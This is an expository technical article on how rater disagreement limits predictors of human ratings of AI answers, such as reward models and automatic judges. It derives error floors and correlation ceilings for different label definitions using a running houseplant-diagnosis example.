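# Irreducible error and the ceiling on human-rated targets in AI evaluation

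## What is being predicted when people rate an AI system

Developers judge an AI system's answers largely by asking people to rate them. A *rater* reads an answer and marks it as helpful or unhelpful, gives it a score, or picks the better of two. The system that produced the answers is the *rated model*. Human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, so developers also build *predictors*, programs meant to reproduce the ratings people would give.

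A reward model is a predictor that takes the place of a person during training. It scores a language model's answers, and the training procedure pushes the language model towards answers with high scores. Another predictor, the automatic judge, is a language model that rates a system's outputs in an evaluation. Before relying on a judge, evaluators usually collect several human ratings of each item, merge them into one "gold label" and count how often the judge matches it. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) describes and criticises this practice. Preference leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena use human votes more directly. Visitors choose between two models' answers, and a statistical model turns the votes into estimated win rates.

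The label must be specified before we can say how much rater disagreement limits a predictor, because a limit on predicting one person's rating may not apply to predicting the mean of several. Raters often disagree about the same answer, and many researchers conclude that this disagreement limits any predictor. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), a study of how people's expectations affect their evaluations of language models, calls human agreement the "practical ceiling" for an automatic judge on subjective questions, on the grounds that a judge can't reasonably be expected to agree with raters more than they agree with each other. However, the two figures it compares measure different things. The human figure is the average correlation between pairs of individual raters, while the judge's figure is its correlation with the mean of three raters.

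### One answer, four labels

Suppose a user asks an AI model why a houseplant's leaves are turning yellow. The model replies that the plant is getting too much water and lists steps for drying out the soil, but the plant actually has spider mites. If everyone in a large population of raters read this exchange under the same instructions, 70% would call the answer helpful.

The simplest label is the *single-rater label*, the verdict of one rater drawn at random from the population. For this answer it is "helpful" seven times in ten and "unhelpful" the other three, and nothing in the exchange determines which. Much data has had this form. In a 2015 essay quoted in Gala's *Imperfect and uncertain labels in computer vision*, Aroyo and Welty wrote that in standard practice most examples, often more than 90%, get a label from only one person each.

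A *panel label* is the average or the majority vote of a finite number of raters. Five raters might split four to one over the plant answer, which gives an average of 0.8 and a majority for "helpful". Another five might split three to two, and about one panel in six would have a majority for "unhelpful". A panel of five cannot produce an average of 0.7.

The final label also depends on the rule for merging raters' votes. Kucharski's *When is the 'ground truth' not quite the whole truth?* gives an example from GoEmotions, a set of 58,000 Reddit comments tagged with emotions. Five raters read the comment "Good because I've been waiting since September!" and gave five different answers, some with more than one tag. The dataset's creators kept only tags that at least two raters had chosen, which left "approval", a tag that three of the five had not picked.

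The *expected human annotation* is the average rating that the whole population would give under fixed instructions or, for categories, the full distribution of ratings. For the plant answer it is 0.7. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) defines the distribution as the probability that a person drawn at random from a given population assigns a particular label under particular guidelines and in a particular context. Changing the population, the guidelines, the context or the set of permitted labels produces a different target. The population might be all the users of a system in one region, or only licensed radiologists.

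Nobody observes the expected human annotation directly. The mean of a panel's ratings is a noisy estimate of it, as *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) notes for ratings of how safe a scene looks. A *soft label*, which records the share of raters who chose each option, is also a noisy estimate. Inoshita therefore distinguishes scoring against one random rater, against the majority vote of the raters who happened to take part, and against the distribution of annotations.

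The last of these is the *external target*, a fact that holds whatever the raters say. The plant is not overwatered, so the label for the diagnosis is "false", even though most raters liked the answer. Kucharski's example is the weight of an ox at a livestock competition, which hundreds of people guessed, as Francis Galton reported in 1907. Their average guess was 1,197 pounds, and the true weight was 1,198. But crowds can also be wrong together. The gap between the expected human annotation and the external target is the *systematic rater error*, and adding more raters does not close it. Some questions, such as whether an answer is pleasant to read, have no external target because they depend on what readers think.

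Different uses of ratings can have different targets. A leaderboard is meant to estimate the expected human annotation among its visitors. Studies that validate a judge mostly score it against a panel label, and a developer who wants truthful answers needs the external target, regardless of the ratings.

### Why raters disagree

Some of the 30% who reject the plant answer, and some of the other 70%, will have made a mistake, such as skimming the answer or clicking the wrong button. In *The “Problem” of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) proposed the term "human label variation" for the differences that remain once such errors are set aside, where raters have given their best judgement and more than one label is plausible. She preferred "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that the competing views cannot all hold.

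A second source is the item or the instructions. "Helpful" could mean that the advice would save the plant, or that the answer is clear and on topic, and raters may not know which meaning the researchers intended. Guerdan, Wallach and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy*, call a task ambiguous when it lacks enough information to identify one interpretation, and vague when it does not make the cutoff clear. A rater who knows that "helpful" means "useful to this user" may still not know how useful an answer must be to count as helpful.

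In either case a careful rater can find more than one rating correct. This is called *rating indeterminacy*. Most rating forms accept only one choice, so a rater who would defend both "helpful" and "unhelpful" has to pick one, and the way people pick adds variation that does not come from carelessness or conviction. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, an earlier version of the 2025 paper on judges by Guerdan and colleagues, models this forced-choice effect separately from lapses of attention and from real differences in interpretation. It also describes a form on which raters tick every option they consider reasonable.

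Raters also have settled differences of opinion. Some people want a short answer about their plant and others want a checklist, and they will still want the same thing next week. *Diverging Preferences* (2024), which analyzes why raters disagree when they compare AI answers, lists individual tastes in length and format among the causes. It also lists prompts so underspecified that two answers address different but valid readings, and mistakes that some raters miss or take less seriously than others. This last cause shows that the sources of disagreement overlap. A rater who grows houseplants may doubt the overwatering diagnosis while the rest see nothing wrong with it, and that difference is stable even though it isn't a matter of taste.

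Variation in ratings is predictable only if it has a pattern. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) sorts the sources of variation into those in the data, the task and the raters. It also separates systematic from random variation, because a model can learn the structure of systematic variation. Given a rater's history, a predictor could learn that this person marks down long answers, but not when they will click the wrong button.

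Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, put most of this into one equation. They treat labelling as a form of measurement, as survey researchers and psychometricians treat a questionnaire, with each observed response equal to a true value plus error. When rater *i* labels item *j* on occasion *t*, the response on an underlying numerical scale is

$$Y_{ijt} = \mu_j + \beta_j + \rho_i + \sigma_{ijt}.$$

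Here $\mu_j$ is the item's true value. The term $\beta_j$ is error that the item induces in everyone because it is hard or ambiguous, $\rho_i$ is the rater's standing tendency, such as strictness or a lack of expertise, and $\sigma_{ijt}$ is momentary noise. Chew and colleagues illustrate the terms with a fact-checking task. If a rater accepts "Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth" on one occasion and rejects it on another, the error comes from $\sigma$. If a rater lacks medical knowledge and gets a claim about vitamin D wrong both times, it comes from $\rho$. If both raters make the same mistake about a claim that coffee cures depression, it comes from $\beta$.

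The equation also shows how the four targets differ. A single-rater label contains every term. Averaging over a panel shrinks the contributions of $\rho$ and $\sigma$, and averaging over the whole population removes them, if one counts each rater's tendency as a departure from the population's average. What is left is $\mu_j + \beta_j$, the expected human annotation, while the external target is $\mu_j$ alone. (With yes-or-no labels the terms act through a probability curve and do not simply add up, but $\beta$ still survives the averaging.)

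All this assumes that each item has one true value. For judgements such as whether a remark is offensive, Chew and colleagues relax that assumption and give each rater a personal truth, $\mu_{ij} = \mu_j + \delta_{ij}$, where $\delta_{ij}$ is a stable difference in how that rater reads that item. A rater then errs only by departing from their own considered view. To test whether truth is shared or personal, they use a dataset in which four raters labelled 500 pairs of sentences and gave written reasons. Two months later, the same raters judged the pooled labels and reasons, including their own. A shared truth is a reasonable model if the rejected labels cluster on particular items, while personal truths fit better if acceptance depends on who is judging whom. They expect most real tasks to be mixtures. Helpfulness looks like one, because raters can judge the plant answer on its facts and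 also on its length and tone.

### What makes an error irreducible

The *irreducible error*, or floor, is the error that the best possible predictor would still make. When the score is the share of wrong classifications, statisticians call this floor the *Bayes error*. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) defines it as the best achievable error rate for a given data distribution. The floor depends on what the predictor sees, how the label is defined and which scoring rule is used.

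The irreducible error in predicting a rating depends on the predictor's inputs. In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) argue that aleatoric (irreducible) uncertainty is not an absolute notion, because cases that overlap under one description may be separable under a richer one. A predictor given only the exchange about the plant cannot predict which raters will object. If it is also given each rater's past votes, it can do so in some cases, and the minimum error in predicting a single rater's label falls.

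The definition of the label matters even more. With the item, the rater population and the instructions fixed, the error floor is zero if the target is the expected human annotation and above zero if it is the vote of one random rater. The floor also depends on how predictions are scored. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) starts from a decision and the loss attached to mistakes. The uncertainty left in a prediction is a variance under squared error and an entropy under a logarithmic score for probability forecasts, so evaluators who use different losses have no reason to report the same floor.

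The process that produces the labels can change too. Gala's lecture says that error is "irreducible" only while that process stays fixed. More samples of the same kind do not help, but additional information or more meticulous raters may. *Uncertainty in Natural Language Generation* (2023) notes that if guidelines influence how much raters' responses vary, rewriting them can reduce variability that is usually called irreducible. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) goes further and treats reducibility as depending on both the uncertainty and the kinds of data one may collect. For example, a million more votes on the plant answer would not reduce uncertainty about why the leaves are yellow, but looking at their undersides would settle it.

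Tightening the instructions can lower the floor by changing the question raters answer. Aroyo and Welty objected that ever more precise guidelines remove disagreement without improving quality, because they make people choose labels they may not believe. Whether or not this is true in general, it is a problem if new instructions say that "helpful" means "polite and on topic". Raters will agree more, with perhaps 95% approving the plant answer, but they will be judging its politeness and relevance rather than whether it helps.

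### Two ceilings

Irreducible error limits how high a score can go, but evaluators use "ceiling" for two separate limits. The first is how closely a predictor, such as a reward model or an automatic judge, can match human ratings. The second is how high the rated model's answers can score with a panel.

A predictor's best possible accuracy and the rated model's approval rate are easy to confuse because they can be equal, as they are for the plant answer. Its approval rate is 70%, and the best way to predict a random rater's verdict is to always guess "helpful", which is right 70% of the time. For a worse answer that only 30% of raters would call helpful, the best guess is "unhelpful", which is still right 70% of the time, but the approval rate is 30%. When nearly all raters agree that an answer is bad, their verdicts are easy to predict and the rated model's score is low.

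Guerdan and colleagues distinguish a judge's item-by-item agreement with people from the accuracy of its totals across a test set, such as the share of toxic outputs or one model's win rate against another. A judge that errs equally often in both directions gets the total right even if many of its individual ratings are wrong.

A rated model's highest possible score depends on the answers it could give. Disagreement over one answer about a yellowing plant does not limit the score of another, which might identify the mites and satisfy nearly everybody. Rater mistakes lower the maximum a little, since a few raters will press the wrong button whatever they read. Stable differences in preference can lower it much more. If a third of the population wants two sentences and the rest want a full checklist, no single answer may please everyone, and a model that does not know who is asking will leave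 some people dissatisfied. This limit cannot be inferred from the limit on a judge that predicts ratings. A judge that forecasts the split exactly, with two thirds for the checklist and one third against, makes no error about the expected human annotation.

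## Derivations: the lowest possible error under each definition of the label

The lowest possible error is that of a predictor that has the exact distribution of the rater population's responses to an item, but no information about which rater will be drawn. Let $x$ be the predictor's input, here the exchange about the yellowing plant. Let $Y$ be the rating of one randomly drawn rater, 1 for "helpful" and 0 for "unhelpful". The expected human annotation is $m(x) = E[Y \mid x]$, which is 0.7 for this exchange, and individual ratings have variance $\sigma^2(x)$ around it. For yes-or-no ratings, this variance equals $m(x)(1-m(x))$, which is 0.21 here.

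### Squared error

Suppose the predictor outputs a number $f(x)$ and its penalty is the squared distance to the label. Split the distance $Y-f$ into $(Y-m)+(m-f)$ and square it. The cross term averages to zero because $Y-m$ does, which leaves

$$E[(Y-f)^2 \mid x] = \sigma^2(x) + (m(x)-f(x))^2.$$

No choice of $f$ changes $\sigma^2$. Answering 0.7 makes the other term zero, so the average penalty is 0.21. Answering 1 because most people approve raises the average penalty to 0.21 + 0.09 = 0.30.

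If the label is the average of $k$ independently drawn raters, its mean is still $m$ but its variance falls to $\sigma^2/k$. With ten raters, the lowest possible error is therefore 0.021. If the label is $m$ itself, it has no variance, so the lowest possible error is zero.

The floor for a whole test set is the average of the floors for its items, so it depends on which items the evaluator picked. With single-rater labels, the floor is 0.0475 for an item that 95% of people approve and 0.25 for an evenly split item.

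### Classification error

When the predictor must name one label and the evaluator counts mistakes, the predictor does best by naming the most common verdict. The lowest possible error against a single rater is then one minus the share of raters who gave that verdict, which is the formula Inoshita uses. For the plant answer it is 0.30. If people split 50%, 30% and 20% among three options, it would be 0.50.

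The majority vote of a small panel is also random. Five raters return "unhelpful" when two or fewer of them approve, and the probabilities of zero, one and two approvals add up to

$$0.3^5 + 5(0.7)(0.3^4) + 10(0.7^2)(0.3^3) \approx 0.163.$$

When the label is the majority vote of five raters, always answering "helpful" is wrong about 16% of the time, and no predictor can do better. This error falls to 8% with eleven raters and under 2% with 25. It falls much more slowly for a contested item. If 52% of the population approves, the lowest possible error is 46% with five raters and still about 34% with 101.

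Panels with an even number of raters can tie, and the floor then depends on the tie rule. Four raters split two against two on the plant answer 26% of the time. If the evaluator breaks ties with a coin, the floor is 0.216, the same as for three raters, so adding a fourth rater doesn't lower it. If a cautious evaluator counts ties as "unhelpful", the panel returns "unhelpful" 35% of the time, and the floor is higher than for a single rater. Discarding tied items lowers the floor to 0.114, but mostly by removing contested items from the test.

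If the label is the majority verdict of the whole population, the lowest possible error is zero, because the input determines which verdict is more common. An exact 50–50 split has no majority, but any fixed tie-breaking rule keeps the lowest possible error at zero. If the label is instead the majority verdict of a finite panel with an odd number of raters, the lowest possible error on such an item is 50%, however large the panel is.

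### Cross-entropy

Cross-entropy applies to predictors that output probabilities. The penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the label that came up, so confident mistakes are expensive. If $p$ is the true distribution of ratings and $q$ is the forecast, the average penalty is

$$H(p) + D(p \,\|\, q).$$

The entropy $H(p)$ measures how unpredictable a single vote is. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D(p\,\|\,q)$ measures how far the forecast is from the true distribution, and is zero when they match. For a 70–30 split, the entropy is 0.88 bits, which is also the expected log loss of a 70% forecast. A 90% forecast has an expected log loss of 1.10 bits, of which 0.22 is divergence.

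Adding raters does not lower the 0.88. Cross-entropy against a soft label is the average of the penalties for the votes in it, so its expected value is the same for one vote as for ten thousand. Divergence from a panel's soft label, however, shrinks as the panel grows, because the panel's vote shares approach the true ones. The table gives the floors for the plant answer.

| Label | Squared error | Classification error | Cross-entropy (bits) | Divergence from the label (bits) |
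|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rater | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Five raters | 0.042 | 0.16 | 0.88 | 0.17 |
| Ten raters, ties broken by coin | 0.021 | 0.10 | 0.88 | 0.08 |
| Whole population | 0 | 0 | 0.88 | 0 |

A perfect forecast therefore has a cross-entropy of 0.88 bits. Evaluators can easily misread this as a defect in the predictor, or as a limit on how well anyone can know what people think of the answer.

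### Why the floor vanishes for the expected annotation

Under squared error, the lowest possible error for any target $T$ is the average of $\mathrm{Var}(T \mid x)$, the variance that remains once the input is known. It is zero exactly when the input determines the target. The expected human annotation, $m(x)$, is by definition a function of $x$, so its lowest possible error is zero however much people disagree.

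Several conditions have to hold. The rater population and instructions must stay fixed. The target must be the average over the whole population, given the same input the predictor sees. The evaluator must compare the prediction with that average, not with individual votes.

A zero floor means that a perfect predictor exists as a mathematical function, though it may be impossible to build. By the squared-error identity above, $m(x)$ has the lowest average error against single votes. With enough items and capacity, a predictor trained on one noisy vote per item can therefore approach the expected annotation without being trained on it directly.

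Jeon and Van Roy (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Neural Scaling Laws*, analyse a learning problem with this structure. In their example an infinitely wide neural network assigns each input a probability, and a yes-or-no label is then drawn with that probability. A smaller network has to learn the probabilities from the labels. Even an omniscient predictor pays the entropy of the labels, so Jeon and Van Roy subtract it and call the rest, which is a divergence, the reducible error. They bound that error by

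$$\frac{I(F;\tilde F)}{T} + \text{misspecification error}.$$

Here $F$ is the network that generated the data, $\tilde F$ is its best approximation within the smaller model, and $T$ is the number of training examples. The numerator is the amount of information the learner must acquire to identify $\tilde F$, and its contribution to the error shrinks as $T$ grows. The misspecification error arises because the smaller network cannot represent the larger one exactly, and more examples do not reduce it. In the worked case, this error is at most $3K/n$, where $n$ is the width of the learner's network and $K$ describes the complexity of the generating one. With $K=100$ and a width of 10,000, the bound is 0.03 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The true error may be smaller, but an error of this kind could make a reward model keep predicting 0.8 for the plant answer after any number of votes, because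 the model is too small to distinguish this exchange from similar ones that people like better.

The test set adds a separate problem because its labels come from panels of raters, not the whole population. Against panels of ten, a predictor that correctly predicts 0.7 has an expected squared error of 0.021, and one that predicts 0.8 has 0.031. The difference of 0.01 is the same as it would be against the expected annotation. Panel noise raises every predictor's expected squared error by the same amount, so it doesn't change their ranking by that measure. But an evaluator would be wrong to read the 0.021 as the first predictor's own error.

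These derivations assume that each item gets a fresh random panel. If the same five people rate every item, their habits carry over from item to item, and a predictor can learn them. Its error against those five can then fall below $\sigma^2/5$, until only the error from their momentary lapses remains, but it has learned those five people's tastes rather than the population's.

### What raters know and the predictor does not

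Suppose the population consists of two equal groups. Beginners approve of the plant answer at a rate of 0.9, and experienced growers, who doubt the diagnosis, at a rate of 0.5. The population average is still 0.7. The law of total variance divides the variance of a single vote between the groups $g$:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid x) = E[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid x,g)] + \mathrm{Var}(E[Y \mid x,g]).$$

The votes have a variance of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 in one group and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 in the other, which average 0.17. The group averages each lie 0.2 from the overall average, which adds 0.2² = 0.04. The total is the original 0.21.

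The floor now depends on whose opinion is the target. For the average of the whole population, it is still zero, even without group information. But the target could be the expected rating of the user's own group, as it might be for an assistant that adapts to its users. Without group information, a predictor can then do no better than 0.7 for everyone, which gives a squared error of 0.04. Group information lowers this error to zero. It also lowers the floor for a single vote from 0.21 to 0.17.

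Knowing the group lowers the cross-entropy floor for a single vote from 0.88 to 0.73 bits but leaves the classification floor at 0.30. "Helpful" is still a best guess for both groups, and it is wrong for 10% of beginners and 50% of growers, which averages to 0.30. Accuracy alone therefore doesn't show that group membership carries information about the vote.

Recruitment affects the floor for the same reason. If an evaluator fills each panel from a single group, and that group is chosen at random and not recorded, the floor against the panel's average is $0.04 + 0.17/k$. With ten raters it is 0.057, compared with 0.021 under simple random sampling, and no number of raters brings it below 0.04. With five raters from each group it would be 0.017.

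The predictor may also lack information about the item. For example, raters might see a photograph of the plant while the predictor gets only the text. Approval might be 0.5 for the half of such exchanges that come with a photograph and 0.9 for the rest. The floor for predicting the average rating from people who saw everything would then again be 0.04. A user who rates their own conversation may know even more, such as whether the plant recovered. In these cases, the floor would be above zero even if everyone with the same information gave the same rating.

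### When ratings stand in for a fact

Now let the target be an external fact $t$, such as whether the diagnosis is correct. An evaluator asks $k$ raters and uses their average $\bar Y_k$ as an estimate. Splitting the error around $m$, as before, gives

$$E[(\bar Y_k - t)^2] = \frac{\sigma^2}{k} + (m-t)^2.$$

The variance term shrinks as the panel grows, but the other term, the square of the systematic rater error, does not depend on $k$. Suppose the overwatering diagnosis is false, so $t=0$, but 70% of people would call it correct. The expected squared error is then 0.70 with one rater, 0.511 with ten and 0.49 with the entire population.

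When most of the population is mistaken about an item, a larger panel's majority vote is more likely to be wrong. If one rater is wrong with probability 0.70, the majority vote of five raters is wrong with probability 0.84, and that of eleven with probability 0.92.

This formula gives the error of the ratings as a measurement of the fact. A predictor that outputs exactly the expected rating has the systematic part of that error, but other predictors need not. Suppose raters approve 90% of correct diagnoses and 70% of incorrect ones, and half of all diagnoses are incorrect. A predictor that outputs the expected rating has a mean squared error against the truth of (0.01 + 0.49)/2 = 0.25, which is no better than answering 0.5 every time. But someone who has learned the two approval rates, perhaps by having a botanist check a few plants, can apply a cutoff of 0.8 to the predictor's output and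 classify every diagnosis correctly.

Systematic rating errors prevent a learner from recovering the truth only when correct and incorrect diagnoses receive the same expected rating and the learner has no information besides ratings. If 20% of the diagnoses with 90% approval are false, and nothing else distinguishes them from the true ones, the best guess is wrong for 20% of that group. A predictor that can also inspect the leaves is not limited in this way. Whether the truth can be recovered despite people's errors about AI answers is an empirical question, and the studies of honesty ratings provide some evidence on it.

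### Theories of a floor under all human supervision

Several recent papers argue that systems trained on human judgements have a minimum error that scaling cannot remove. *Human Supervision as an Information Bottleneck* (Rodriguez Dominguez, 2026) makes the broadest claim. It treats human supervision as a channel that transmits only some of the information about a latent target $Y^*$, and concludes that any learner that depends on this channel has a strictly positive *excess risk*, meaning error above the best achievable against $Y^*$.

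Rodriguez Dominguez's central theorem rests on three assumptions: all information about $Y^*$ comes through the human channel, training finds the best fit to the human signals, and every predictor that best fits those signals falls short of the optimum for $Y^*$ by at least some $\gamma_H > 0$. Under these assumptions, the learner's excess risk is, in the limit, at least $\gamma_H$. The proof shows that the learner ends up among the best fits to the human signals, and the positive floor then follows directly from the third assumption.

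The assumption may well be true when $Y^*$ is a fact that people misjudge. It fails when $Y^*$ is the expected human annotation, the learner minimises squared error against votes, and the model class contains $m(x)$. The best fit to the votes is then $m(x)$, which is also the target, so $\gamma_H$ is zero and the theorem does not apply.

Rodriguez Dominguez also divides the floor into contributions from annotation noise, distorted preferences and the loss of meaning when people put judgements into words. Under squared error the noise contribution should be zero, because the paper describes this noise as having a mean of zero. Such noise adds variance to the votes without changing the function that fits them best. It slows learning, but its effect averages out with enough data.

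Another of the paper's theorems, about reinforcement learning from human feedback, is wrong as stated. Under this theorem, if human bias differs between policies (ways for the model to behave), the policy people like best must be worse than the truly best one. But if raters exaggerate by adding to each policy's score a bonus equal to its true quality, the bias differs between policies and the best policy still scores highest. Bias leads people to prefer a worse policy only if it changes which policy scores highest.

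The paper is more convincing about targets that ratings cannot identify. If two different truths would produce the same distribution of human signals for the same input, no learner can tell from those signals which truth holds. This applies to the false diagnoses that people approve as often as true ones. Rodriguez Dominguez also accepts that outside evidence, such as running a program or looking something up, can lower or remove the error floor.

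The experiments add little support. On real preference data, where a predictor picks the better of two answers, every reported accuracy is below 0.5, which is chance level. Accuracy that low cannot reveal a limit set by human supervision. Models trained only on human preferences were also mostly still improving with more data. The accuracy of RoBERTa-base, a small language model, rose from 0.349 with 2,000 training examples to 0.457 with 16,000. In a test on school mathematics problems, human-only supervision reached an accuracy of 0.696, and adding an auxiliary signal raised it as high as 1.000. However, that signal was the correctness of the answer, so the gain shows only that a system does better when it is told which answer is correct.

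Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, derives a floor from the limited capacity of human feedback. The target is again latent. Cao calls it "what humans truly want", and models feedback as a two-step process in which people compress their values into a judgement and then put the judgement into words. Suppose there are $M$ possible targets, all equally likely, each needing a different response. With a penalty of 1 for the wrong response, and with information in bits, the bound becomes

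$$\text{error} \ge 1 - \frac{C+1}{\log_2 M},$$

where $C$ is the amount of information about the target that the feedback can carry. With 1,024 possible targets and one yes-or-no answer, $C$ is at most one bit and the error is at least 0.8. Once the feedback carries nine bits, the bound drops to zero and no longer rules anything out.

Cao points out that the number of training labels does not appear in the formula, and concludes that more labels alone cannot get past the bound. But the formula describes a learner that receives one limited message about each newly drawn target. If people answer $k$ independent questions about the same target, their answers can carry up to $k$ times as much information. The bound limits how well a learner can guess a particular person's wishes from a single click. It sets no minimum error for predicting an item's expected annotation, which a learner can estimate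 by pooling many people's votes. Cao also proves the bound for a deliberately constructed set of targets, so applying it to an actual population requires evidence that people's values are as varied and as hard to convey as those targets.

In *NL-PAC*, Anahtarci (2026) considers ambiguous instructions given to a language model that supplies the labels. One example is an instruction to mark comments as toxic or safe that does not say whether sarcasm counts. On one reading, "That was a brilliant move, genius" is toxic, and on another, only literal insults are. If the labels come out the same whichever reading the designer had in mind, nobody can tell from them which reading is right.

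Suppose two readings of the label differ on a fraction $D$ of items. Any yes-or-no classifier is wrong on each of those items under one reading or the other, so its two error rates add up to at least $D$, and the larger is at least $D/2$. For instance, if "would save the plant" and "is clear and on topic" differ on 40% of answers, a learner that cannot determine which was meant risks an error of at least 20%, however many labels it has.

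The target here is the intended reading of the instructions. The expected human annotation is still well defined when the wording is vague, as the average over however people read it, and its floor is zero. Anahtarci measures ambiguity in the labelling model and does not claim to have measured it in people. He counts an item as ambiguous when the model gives at least two labels a probability above a chosen threshold, so the estimate depends on the threshold. A 70–30 split is ambiguous at a threshold of 0.25 but not at 0.35. In his test of one small model, Qwen 2.5-3B, one prompt produced a positive floor but a paraphrase of it did not.

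*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) defines a "reliability ceiling" as the share of the uncertainty about an output that the input resolves, $I(X;Y)/H(Y)$. The target is a single output drawn from the many that might be acceptable, like a label from a single rater. For ratings, this ceiling can be very low even when nothing is wrong with the predictor. Suppose 70% of people approve of half the answers in a test set and 30% approve of the other half. A single vote on a randomly chosen answer has one bit of uncertainty, and 0.88 bits remain once we know which answer was rated, so the ceiling is 0.12. Yet a predictor that outputs 0.7 for the first half and 0.3 for the second has no error against the expected annotation.

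Majumdar divides the shortfall into a resolvable part, due to missing context that someone could supply, and a subjective part that no context can settle. In the two-group example, the difference between the growers' and beginners' averages is resolvable, since a record of each rater's experience would supply the context. The subjective part is permanent only for a system that has to match one person's verdict, because a system that has to report how opinion divides can do so correctly.

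### Why a scaling curve can level off elsewhere

Researchers often look for a floor by plotting a model's loss against its size or its training data and extending the curve. A common formula for language models, known as the Chinchilla scaling law, is

$$L(N,D) = \frac{A}{N^\alpha} + \frac{B}{D^\beta} + E,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is now the amount of training data, and the other quantities are fitted constants. The constant $E$ is usually called the irreducible loss. Majumdar identifies it with $H(Y \mid X)$, the entropy of the output given the input. That identification holds in the limit where model size and data both grow without bound, and where the model can represent the true distribution. A fitted asymptote may be something else.

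In many experiments only the amount of data varies, so the loss curve levels off at $E + A/N^\alpha$ rather than at $E$. The term $A/N^\alpha$ is the error caused by the model's limited size, which is the misspecification error that Jeon and Van Roy separate from the error due to limited data. For example, if raters split 70–30 on every item, the irreducible error is 0.88 bits. If a reward model trained on their votes levels off at 0.93 bits, a larger model might remove the other 0.05. Majumdar derives a law in which the scarcer resource alone determines the reducible loss, so adding data to a model that is too small barely reduces the loss.

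The asymptote also depends on the formula, because it lies outside the range of the measurements. Consider two possible learning curves for a reward model, with loss in bits:

$$0.88 + 0.5\,D^{-0.2} \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.90 + 0.667\,D^{-0.268}.$$

Between a thousand and a hundred thousand ratings, the two curves never differ by more than about 0.003 bits, which ordinary experimental noise could easily hide. Yet they level off at different values, and an evaluator who trusted the second curve would mistake 0.02 bits of avoidable error for irreducible error. Jeon and Van Roy note that the formulas in the best-known scaling studies rested on small-scale results or on informal and partly speculative analysis. One of those studies tested models for which parameters multiplied by training tokens ranged from about $10^{18}$ to $10^{22}$, and extrapolated to about $10^{24}$.

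Benchmark scores that have stopped rising are weaker evidence still. Majumdar compares public benchmarks and finds that the leading models cluster well below the maximum score on most of the writing tests. He takes this as a sign of subjective context that no model can resolve, but the models could also cluster because training on similar data by similar methods gave them a shared weakness.

Knowing the entropy is not enough to determine the Bayes error, which is the lowest possible rate of wrong classifications. Suppose two test sets have single-rater labels. People split 70–30 on every item in the first set. In the second, they split evenly on 88% of the items and are unanimous on the rest. The entropy is 0.88 bits in both, so their loss curves would approach the same asymptote, but the Bayes error is 0.30 for the first set and 0.44 for the second.

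## Derivations: the highest possible correlation with a panel's average rating

Many evaluations report the correlation between a predictor's scores and a panel's average ratings, rather than an error rate or log loss. Pearson's correlation, the usual measure, is 1 when the two sets of numbers lie on a rising straight line and 0 when they have no linear relation. It ignores scale and offset, so a predictor whose scores are all ten points too high can still reach 1. Rater disagreement limits this measure too. The limit follows from classical test theory, which psychologists use to estimate how much of a test score is noise.

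### The square root of reliability

Suppose $k$ independently drawn raters score each answer in a test set. As before, $m(x)$ is an answer's expected human annotation. Let $V$ be the variance of $m(x)$ across the answers, and let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of single ratings around $m(x)$, averaged over the answers. The panel average $\bar Y_k$ equals $m(x)$ plus noise with variance $\sigma^2/k$. Its *reliability* is the share of its variance that comes from differences between answers:

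$$\rho_k = \frac{V}{V + \sigma^2/k}.$$

A predictor that outputs $m(x)$ exactly has covariance $V$ with the panel average, because the noise is uncorrelated with $m(x)$. Dividing by the two standard deviations gives

$$\mathrm{Corr}(m, \bar Y_k) = \frac{V}{\sqrt{V}\,\sqrt{V+\sigma^2/k}} = \sqrt{\rho_k}.$$

No other predictor can have a higher expected correlation. Any score that depends only on the item is also uncorrelated with the noise, so its correlation with the panel average is its correlation with $m(x)$ multiplied by $\sqrt{\rho_k}$. Dividing an observed correlation by $\sqrt{\rho_k}$ estimates the predictor's correlation with $m(x)$, the expected human annotation. For that target, the highest possible correlation is 1 and the lowest possible squared error is zero.

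Suppose 75% of people approve of half the answers in a test set and 25% approve of the other half. Then $V$ is 0.0625 and $\sigma^2$ is 0.1875, so a single vote has a reliability of 0.25. A predictor that outputs the right approval rate for every answer has a correlation of only 0.50 with single votes.

### Estimating reliability from ratings

Evaluators can't observe $V$, but they can estimate reliability with an *intraclass correlation*. The simplest version assumes that raters are assigned to items at random. It compares $MS_B$, which is $k$ times the variance of the items' average ratings, with $MS_W$, the average variance of the ratings within an item:

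$$\mathrm{ICC}(1,1) = \frac{MS_B - MS_W}{MS_B + (k-1)MS_W}, \qquad \mathrm{ICC}(1,k) = \frac{MS_B - MS_W}{MS_B}.$$

The first estimates the reliability of one rater, $\rho_1$, and the second that of the panel average, $\rho_k$. The Spearman–Brown formula converts one into the other:

$$\rho_k = \frac{k\rho_1}{1+(k-1)\rho_1}.$$

If a single rater has a reliability of 0.25, the average of five raters has a reliability of 0.625 and the average of twenty has 0.87. The highest possible correlation with the average rating is the square root of its reliability, or 0.50 for one rater, 0.79 for five and 0.93 for twenty.

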